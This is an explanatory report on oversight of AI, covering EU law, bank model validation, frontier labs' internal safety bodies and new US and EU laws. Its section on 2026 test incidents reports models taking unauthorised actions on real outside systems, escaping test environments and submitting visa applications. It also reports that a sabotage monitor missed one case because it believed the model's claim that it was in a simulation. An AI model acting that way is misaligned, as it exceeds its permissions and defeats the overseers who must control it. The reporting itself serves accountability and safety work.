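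The duty on automation bias is especially weak if "aware" means only that the reviewer has heard of it. A vendor could then put a warning on every screen and still sell a tool whose errors recruiters rarely catch. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of including automation bias, a psychological term, in the Act.

There are good reasons not to write a single detection rate for reviewers into the law. The rate needed to reduce harm differs between systems, and a fixed target would encourage companies to test reviewers with obvious errors. A stop button may also be valuable even if the person operating it catches few individual mistakes, because it lets them end a failure once it is visible.

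The Act may already require more testing than its critics acknowledge. Article 9 obliges providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they define in advance, and to ensure the systems meet the Act's requirements, including human oversight under Article 14. If a provider relies on recruiters to keep discriminatory rankings from doing harm, an authority could reasonably ask for evidence that recruiters notice such rankings when using the tool. But the provider chooses the thresholds, and it could argue that Article 14 only requires it to make oversight possible.

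A further problem is that the provider and the deployer could each satisfy a narrow reading of their own duties without anyone measuring how well the deployer's staff catch the tool's errors. For example, a vendor might test its tool with 50 volunteers who have plenty of time, and an employer might then give it to one recruiter with 1,000 applications to review in a week. The vendor could reduce the problem by publishing the detection rate from its tests and the workload the volunteers had. The employer could then plant errors among its own recruiters' cases and compare the results, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires such a test.

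## Independent checking inside the firm: the example of banks

Bank supervisors in the United States and Britain expect banks to test their own models, and they send examiners to assess the quality of that testing. Banks used statistical models to approve loans long before they had AI agents, so their internal methods for checking models are older and more detailed than those of most companies.

### Three lines of defence

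Banks usually divide risk control among *three lines of defence*. The first line takes the risk. For a model that scores loan applicants, it includes the lending department that uses the scores and the developers who built the model. The second line consists of risk management and compliance staff, who set limits and test the first line's work. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two do their jobs. It reports to the board so the managers it inspects can't suppress its findings.

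A centre of excellence is in the first line if its engineers build the scoring model, but does second-line work if it sets standards and approves models that other teams build. When a centre both builds and approves a model, its staff have a reason to be lenient, because a refusal would waste months of their colleagues' effort. GitLab's central team, which builds AI tools and also reviews their risks, would count as first line for those tools. A bank with such a team would need other people to check the tools.

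The bank could keep the centre as a builder and adviser, and leave approval to a validation team under the chief risk officer. It could also split the centre in two, but this helps only if the two halves have different bosses.

Independent checking can slow the adoption of AI. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on AI with banks and insurers. According to its summary, second-line teams remained cautious about AI, which may delay its introduction. Possible reasons included a shortage of expertise and a wish to demonstrate full compliance. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was desirable or inevitable.

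### How a bank checks a lending model

Supervisors call this work *model risk management*. The current US guidance is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued jointly on 17 April 2026. Its steps are easier to follow with an example, such as a model that estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default.

The bank first enters the model in an inventory, with enough detail for someone to understand its risks. The inventory should also help the bank see risks that models share. If the lending and fraud models use the same faulty income data, they may fail together, even though each looks sound by itself.

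The bank then decides how closely to check the model. Under SR 26-2, this depends on the model's *exposure* (how much business its output affects), its *purpose*, and its *inherent risk*, which rises with complexity, poor data and the number of important assumptions. A model behind $5 billion of loans needs much more scrutiny than one that forecasts queues in branches. The bank may treat the queue model as immaterial and only watch for changes in how staff use it.

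Banks normally validate a model before first using it. Validators examine the model's design and data, and compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default. The bank would expect about 200 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, chance alone would typically move that number by about 14 (the standard deviation, √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)). If 320 borrowers default, chance is not a plausible explanation. A recession might explain the extra defaults, because it hits many borrowers at once, so the validators have to work out whether they resulted from a flaw in the model or a change in the economy.

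However, the comparison covers only people who received a loan, so it can't show how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, the bank would need other evidence, such as how those applicants handled loans from other lenders.

The people who do this work must provide *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve and the other agencies define as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about appropriate changes at any stage of a model's life. This requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Ofqual's advisory group would have failed the last requirement because it couldn't alter the grading algorithm, and so would a validator whose objections the head of lending can ignore.

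After launch, the bank monitors whether changes in customers, products or markets have made the model less reliable. Internal audit examines whether the validators were rigorous and whether staff followed the bank's policies, but does not repeat the validation. Vendor models go through the same process, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

Model reviewers who have a separate team and a formal veto can still be rushed by impatient colleagues. JPMorgan's reviewers had both in January 2012, when they approved a new way of measuring the risk in a London trading portfolio. The bank's investigation, published a year later, found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure, and that they had done little testing against past results. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average,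 which probably halved the volatility it reported. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion.

### What changed in the United States in 2026

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, guidance from 2011. The earlier document was never formally a regulation, but according to an opinion article in American Banker, GAO concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress.

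The agencies now expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks may still need it if they rely heavily on complex models. They also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, a principle they adopted for supervisory guidance generally in 2021. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice.

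SR 26-2 is looser than SR 11-7 about who should validate a model. SR 11-7 generally expected validators to have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result, although it let developers do some of the work if an independent person reviewed it. It also called for a review of each model at least once a year. SR 26-2 keeps independence as part of effective challenge and warns about conflicts between developers and validators. But it sets no fixed review interval, and it says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

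The change to judging validation by its rigour rather than by reporting lines has some merit. A separate department that approves whatever it receives is no use, and a small bank may have only two people who understand the model, one of whom built it. But an examiner can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to the head of lending. To judge whether their review was rigorous, the examiner has to read the work and understand the model. The change therefore makes the examiner's job harder just as the models become more complicated.

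SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but still covers non-generative AI, such as a machine-learning credit score. For anything it doesn't cover, banks should use their own risk management to choose suitable controls. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to address the risks of the excluded systems. The American Banker article agrees that the old framework suited language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it.

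In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In June this was still only a plan, and by early December 2026 there was no sign that the agencies had issued the request.

### What examiners ask in the meantime

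The OCC and the Federal Reserve already ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions checks, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and carried by The Daily Record, *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). The regulators also ask whether the bank can shut a system down, who has the authority to intervene, and what happens if a vendor suffers a security breach. By October they were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

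On 4 November, the OCC announced a framework for these examinations in *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US government's new term for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to consider the consequences of failure and how much power the bank has given the system, rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

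The framework covers human review, testing and independent challenge, among other things. As Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, a human on the loop needs the "practical ability to intervene" as well as the authority. The framework also lists the volume of work among the factors that may determine how closely people are involved. But it sets no requirements for banks, so it fills the gap in SR 26-2 with questions rather than standards. The OCC discloses that it wrote the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Readers have to take the quality of that review on trust, as do most people who rely on human oversight.

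Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations. This matters for the many banks below the $30 billion line.

Policymakers disagree about how much examiners should be able to do when a bank gives a bad answer. Examiners can issue "matters requiring attention", formal notices that a bank must correct a weakness. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* describes revised OCC policies that focus on issues with a material effect on a bank's safety, soundness or legal compliance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies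 that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. Fewer notices about trivial paperwork would let banks concentrate on serious problems, but weak model validation often looks like a paperwork problem until the model fails.

### The British version

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, set out its expectations in a 2023 statement, SS1/23. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Like the American guidance, it covers inventories, tiering, validation and monitoring.

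| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks generally | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with approved internal capital models |
| Validators | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Objective experts; rigour matters more than structure | Independent of the developers |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded |
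| Responsibility | Board and senior management | Clear roles, left to the bank | A named senior manager for the whole framework |

The PRA did not exclude generative AI, so British banks have the opposite complaint from American ones. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, members from finance, technology companies and universities said firms often classify generative AI as high risk under SS1/23, which makes it hard to apply lighter controls to harmless uses. One member questioned whether complexity alone should determine the risk class.

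Most participants at the roundtables nevertheless saw no need yet for detailed AI rules and preferred broad principles because these left room to innovate. Several called SS1/23 a pragmatic basis for adopting AI. Linklaters, a law firm, adds that new standards would overlap with existing rules on consumer protection and executives' responsibilities. Firms naturally prefer rules that leave them more choice, and these firms already had to validate their models and answer to a supervisor, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that companies with neither obligation could manage on principles alone.

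Several participants also doubted that traditional validation could continue in its present form. It relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is not feasible for a large language model. They wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring what the whole system does, and on limiting its actions. The default-rate comparison above would still work, since it needs only predictions and results. An agent that negotiates with customers has no such obvious result to compare, so someone must first decide what counts as a good outcome.

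### An executive who answers for the process

Britain also makes particular people responsible for a bank's activities. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in 2016, regulators must approve people before they take the most senior jobs, and a written statement sets out what each is responsible for. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that regulators can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop a breach.

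Holding an executive responsible for an AI system is quite different from naming a reviewer for each output. Suppose a bank's AI wrongly refuses 300 loan applicants in a month and a reviewer approves every refusal. The reviewer can be asked about each file, but the executive has to explain why the bank chose the system, how many files it gave each reviewer, whether anyone measured how many errors reviewers caught, and what she did when complaints rose. She can't defend herself by saying she never saw the files. This arrangement counters the problem Ben Green described, in which human oversight shifts blame to the front-line employee.

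A harmful outcome doesn't by itself make an executive liable, because the test is whether she took reasonable steps. She may be tempted to hire reviewers because they look like a reasonable step, whether or not they catch anything. A regulator would have to ask for the reviewers' detection rate to find out whether they do.

Regulators have used these powers in response to technology failures. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly supervised its main supplier. A bank that buys an AI system depends on its supplier in much the same way, although this case did not involve AI.

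What counts as reasonable for AI is less clear. Regulation Tomorrow reports that many witnesses complained about this to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. In January 2026 the committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, for practical guidance by the end of the year. According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), some stakeholders think holding executives accountable for AI they don't fully understand is unduly burdensome. The FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect some understanding. The FCA has the better argument where an executive can choose not to use the system. Few executives could explain the inner workings of a large language model, and most of its developers couldn't either, but an executive can more realistically understand what the system may do, how it has failed in tests and how to stop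 it.

In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, objected in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. A few days later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms and technology providers. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the central point is that the business and its senior managers keep their legal obligations when an AI agent does the work.

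The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) describes proposals from October that would significantly cut the number of roles subject to enhanced checks under the regime.

### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record members' view that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt AI agents and use them in markets as well as back offices. Some members also questioned kill switches, since shutting down one system could hold up payments across the financial system. These are individual members' views, and the minutes state that they do not represent the Bank or the FCA.

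*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a Risk.net article from May 2026, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. In their view, firms should instead assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as they did before AI was part of it.

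In June Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that relying on a human in the loop for all of their actions was "unlikely to be realistic". The agents she was discussing trade in markets or shop and pay for consumers, and they act too fast and too often for the review capacity described earlier. She suggested that finance may need more sophisticated governance and accountability, and raised the possibility of switches that could halt trading across a whole market.

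Seers, reporting for Reuters, read the speech as a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. However, Breeden announced no new rules and did not reject human control. People can still exercise that control through limits and automatic stops like those for coding agents.

This advice is in tension with data protection law. A British bank that replaced its loan reviewers with limits, testing and a responsible executive might satisfy its financial supervisor, but under the ICO's draft guidance its loan refusals would be solely automated decisions. The bank could follow both the advice and the law if it provided the safeguards that such decisions require and kept skilled people to handle the cases that applicants dispute.

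### What other companies can copy

An ordinary company can copy banks' independent checking by having a CV-ranking tool tested by someone outside the project who reports to a different executive and has the power to refuse approval. A company too small for a separate team can pay an outside specialist, although a specialist who wants to be hired again also has a reason to give a favourable review. The company can also name an executive who answers for the tool, but in most industries no regulator approves that person beforehand, and only the company decides whether they face consequences for poor supervision.

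A firm can't give itself a permanent examiner. A bank's validators know that an outsider with legal powers may read their reports, ask why a model stayed in use after it failed a test, and come back next year. An employer with a CV-ranking tool may not hear from any authority until an applicant complains. Its validators can write equally good reports, but outsiders probably won't know if managers ignore them.

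Banks can also face sanctions earlier than other companies. An ordinary company risks a fine if it breaks a specific law, such as the GDPR or the EU AI Act. A bank runs the same risk, but its supervisor can also act against unsafe practices before they cause a loss, so weak testing alone can be grounds for action.

Even this system protects the bank better than it protects loan applicants. The US agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, and SR 26-2 is mainly about consequences for the bank. If a model turns away 500 creditworthy applicants, the bank loses some interest, but each applicant may lose a home. Examination findings are also generally confidential, so a refused applicant may not find out even if the supervisor knows that the bank's lending model is poor. To challenge the decision, the applicant has to rely on consumer, discrimination or data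 protection law.

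## Internal safety bodies at frontier AI companies and the laws that bind them

No American supervisor examines the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, the way the OCC examines a bank. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Their internal safety bodies do some of the work of a corporate centre of excellence, but they consider larger dangers, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. California, New York and the EU have made parts of this process legal duties.

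### From testing to release

A company's own staff do most of the testing. They check what a model could help an attacker do and whether people can get round its safeguards. Outside groups, such as the research non-profit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, also test some models. Staff then write up the risks, an internal safety body or officer gives advice, and senior people decide. The three companies differ mainly in who can challenge that decision.

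Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its current version effective 8 July 2026, calls for regular Risk Reports, which the company publishes with some redactions. Each report describes what the company's models can do, how they could cause harm and what protections are in place, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on releasing a model, and had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, was set up to elect a majority of the company's directors.

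According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must now both approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed rests partly on *marginal* risk, meaning the danger that Anthropic's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. This covers the argument that a dangerous model does little harm because a competitor is about to release a similar one. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers the company selects, according to Anthropic's record of changes.

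Outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and the model is "highly capable". Anthropic decides whether a model meets that standard. A model does so if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend release, further testing or stronger protection, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Since 2024, the committee has had the authority to delay launches, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*.

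OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. A model with *High* capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with *Critical* capability also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, an upcoming model. Later that month, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. It was also preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

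Pausing a run of that size is expensive, so the episode is evidence that a company's internal safety process can change what the company does. But OpenAI ran the tests, interpreted the results and chose when to pause. It could also decide when to resume and which version of its rules would apply.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relied on *safety cases*, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. When a model reached one of the framework's capability thresholds, an internal governance body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. The company named several Google and Google DeepMind councils that could make this decision, including its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council. The framework gave no power to an outside body like Anthropic's trust.

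### What a company can change by itself

A company can change a safety policy it wrote itself. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it separated the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. It now publishes safety goals in a roadmap and grades its own progress, but says the goals are "not hard commitments".

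Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses influence and the ability to study the newest models. The argument is plausible, but it weakens the promise when outsiders would most need it, when competitors are moving fast and stopping would be expensive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled Anthropic employees describing the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

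Some powers are harder to remove. Anthropic's trust has a role in the company's corporate structure, so the company can't abolish it just by publishing a new safety policy. OpenAI's safety committee has some outside backing from terms that Delaware's attorney general announced when the company restructured in October 2025. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI would have to answer to a state official if it ignored those terms. But the terms don't oblige the committee to use its power, and an outsider who learns that it approved a model may not learn how thoroughly it reviewed the model.

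### Three sets of legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

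The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", separately from its rules for high-risk systems. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter that sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission by other means that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

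| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | Its safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to deal with systemic risk |
| What it reports to the authorities | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury; regular summaries of risk from internal use | Safety incidents within 72 hours | The full framework and a report on each model; serious incidents, with a first report due in 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
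| Who checks | The state's emergency services office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position at the end of 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply; the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026 |

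Under SB 53, a voluntary promise can become enforceable once a company puts it in the framework the law requires. If the framework says that a committee will review each model before release and the company skips the review, California's attorney general can sue. But the company chooses most of the details, including the thresholds at which it will act, so the state has less to enforce if the company promises little. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

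Companies can also keep their legal framework separate from their more ambitious policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under California's SB 53 and its public summary under the EU code. When announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in separate documents. A company could therefore drop a voluntary practice without necessarily breaking its legal framework. But SB 53 bars false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a developer can't safely advertise a review it no longer carries out.

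SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, although an earlier version of the bill did. California's officials therefore depend on what companies report and what employees reveal. The law protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Anthropic already had such a channel under its 2025 policy, but the law added the legal protection against retaliation.

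The EU code requires more outside checking than California's law. Signatories must generally have independent evaluators test a model as well as testing it themselves, except in cases such as when they can't find qualified evaluators. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. EU fines can also be much larger. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

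The EU's duties focus on models that companies place on the European market. California's law also requires large developers to report on catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, which matters because a company may use a model for months before the public sees it.

### The 2026 test incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built all the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. As is normal for such tests, the models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

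Isolation of the test environment was the first control to fail. TechSpot mentions a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run an unreleased model without those safeguards. The rule is reasonable, but it would have been more useful before the first incident in January.

The second gap was in monitoring. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or an automatic check with the power to stop it would have had time to act. Anthropic found the incidents only when it went back through its records. It disclosed the first three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment.

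Anthropic's first search for incidents was also incomplete. An AI agent looked through about 141,000 test records, but the search missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting records to share with METR, an outside organisation, and then found the fourth incident, which had happened seven months earlier. They might have found it even without the outside review. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

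Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe because they had never included a test like the ones that went wrong. A new monitor that the company later tried out, designed to catch sabotage and recklessness after the fact, missed the most serious incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's separate live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the same tests.

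Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had said they thought the targets were simulated. After a fuller investigation, they concluded by September that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic says it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements.

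Anthropic notified the affected organisations and published the full record of the most serious incident. It also signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to records and lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. This is more openness than most companies offer after a failure. But unlike a bank, which must let its examiner in, Anthropic chose to grant this access by contract.

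The new laws probably didn't compel much of this disclosure. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and on its account none of the four incidents clearly qualifies. The EU code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is less clear how it applies to a model the company is still testing before release.

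On 4 August an outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported another case in which an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. This happened during the institute's own tests, and the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges the report. Anthropic could not have kept the incident to itself, because the institute held the records.

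### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied mainly on agreements with the companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days to review certain models before release. The review is voluntary, and the government can't use it to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

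*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

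A federal AI task force took its first action in October, after another Anthropic incident. A State Department spokesman said that a model in testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told AI companies to report such incidents, according to Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the task force and the six companies agreed on in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

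The accord calls for an outside auditor, which could add a check that SB 53 lacks. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no set date for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The auditor would also have a reason to be lenient, because the company hires it.

### The dispute over outside control

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that voluntary controls aren't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation based on five principles, which Stanton describes in more detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

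1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
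3. Evaluators placed inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees to its safety practices.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

These powers would address several of the weaknesses described above. An embedded evaluator could question a test environment's internet connection before a model used it, and a regulator could stop a training run that the company's executives wanted to continue. The proposal also extends control from release back to training, when many of the risks of internal use begin.

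Amodei supports legislation mainly because one careless company can endanger the public even if all the others are careful, and only a law can bind every company. He opposes a general pause in AI development because he thinks it is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would delay large benefits. He wants democracies to slow down somewhat while keeping advanced chips from China.

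Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. It also waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on future models. Amodei suggests that a legal waiting period might last 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. The difference is consistent with his reasoning that a company that waited longer alone would fall behind its competitors.

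Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry or its leading firms bend regulation to serve their own interests. Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to promote state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, also reports little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic.

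The charge deserves an answer even if Amodei is sincere. A company with thousands of staff can hire evaluators, follow security rules and withstand a three-month delay more easily than a new competitor. An industry-wide limit on progress could also protect whoever is ahead when it starts. Anthropic also has influence over the details because it employs many of the people who understand how to test these models, and a regulator would probably hire from the same small group.

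But the charge fits some of the five principles better than others. Testing and embedded evaluators would give outsiders power over Anthropic itself, including the power to block its products. The law could also exempt smaller developers, as SB 53 exempts those below $500 million in revenue from its heavier duties. The charge applies more to pacing, since leading companies might welcome a rule that slowed everyone else. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by having the government choose the evaluators and charge the companies for them, so that no evaluator depended on a company for its next contract.

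Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals. It relies on independent organisations for testing and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent testers, but it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would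 also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July, Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act, with uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Companies can fairly complain about having to report the same incident to several authorities under different deadlines.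 Replacing SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a weak national law would simplify reporting, but it would also remove stronger state duties, and companies with models on the European market would still have to report to the EU.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have said AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may cooperate. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027, most of its measures would not start until September 2028, although the government could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

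## What happens when internal controls fail: liability, enforcement and evidence

When a reviewed AI decision harms someone, the organisation that made the decision is usually the first to face legal liability. Organisations are generally liable for the negligence of their staff, and laws on discrimination, insurance and data protection impose most duties on the organisation itself. The reviewer who approved the output may lose a job or a professional licence, and is occasionally prosecuted, but seldom has enough money to be worth suing. The vendor may have to compensate its customer under their contract, but the person harmed usually has no contract with the vendor and needs another legal basis for a claim against it.

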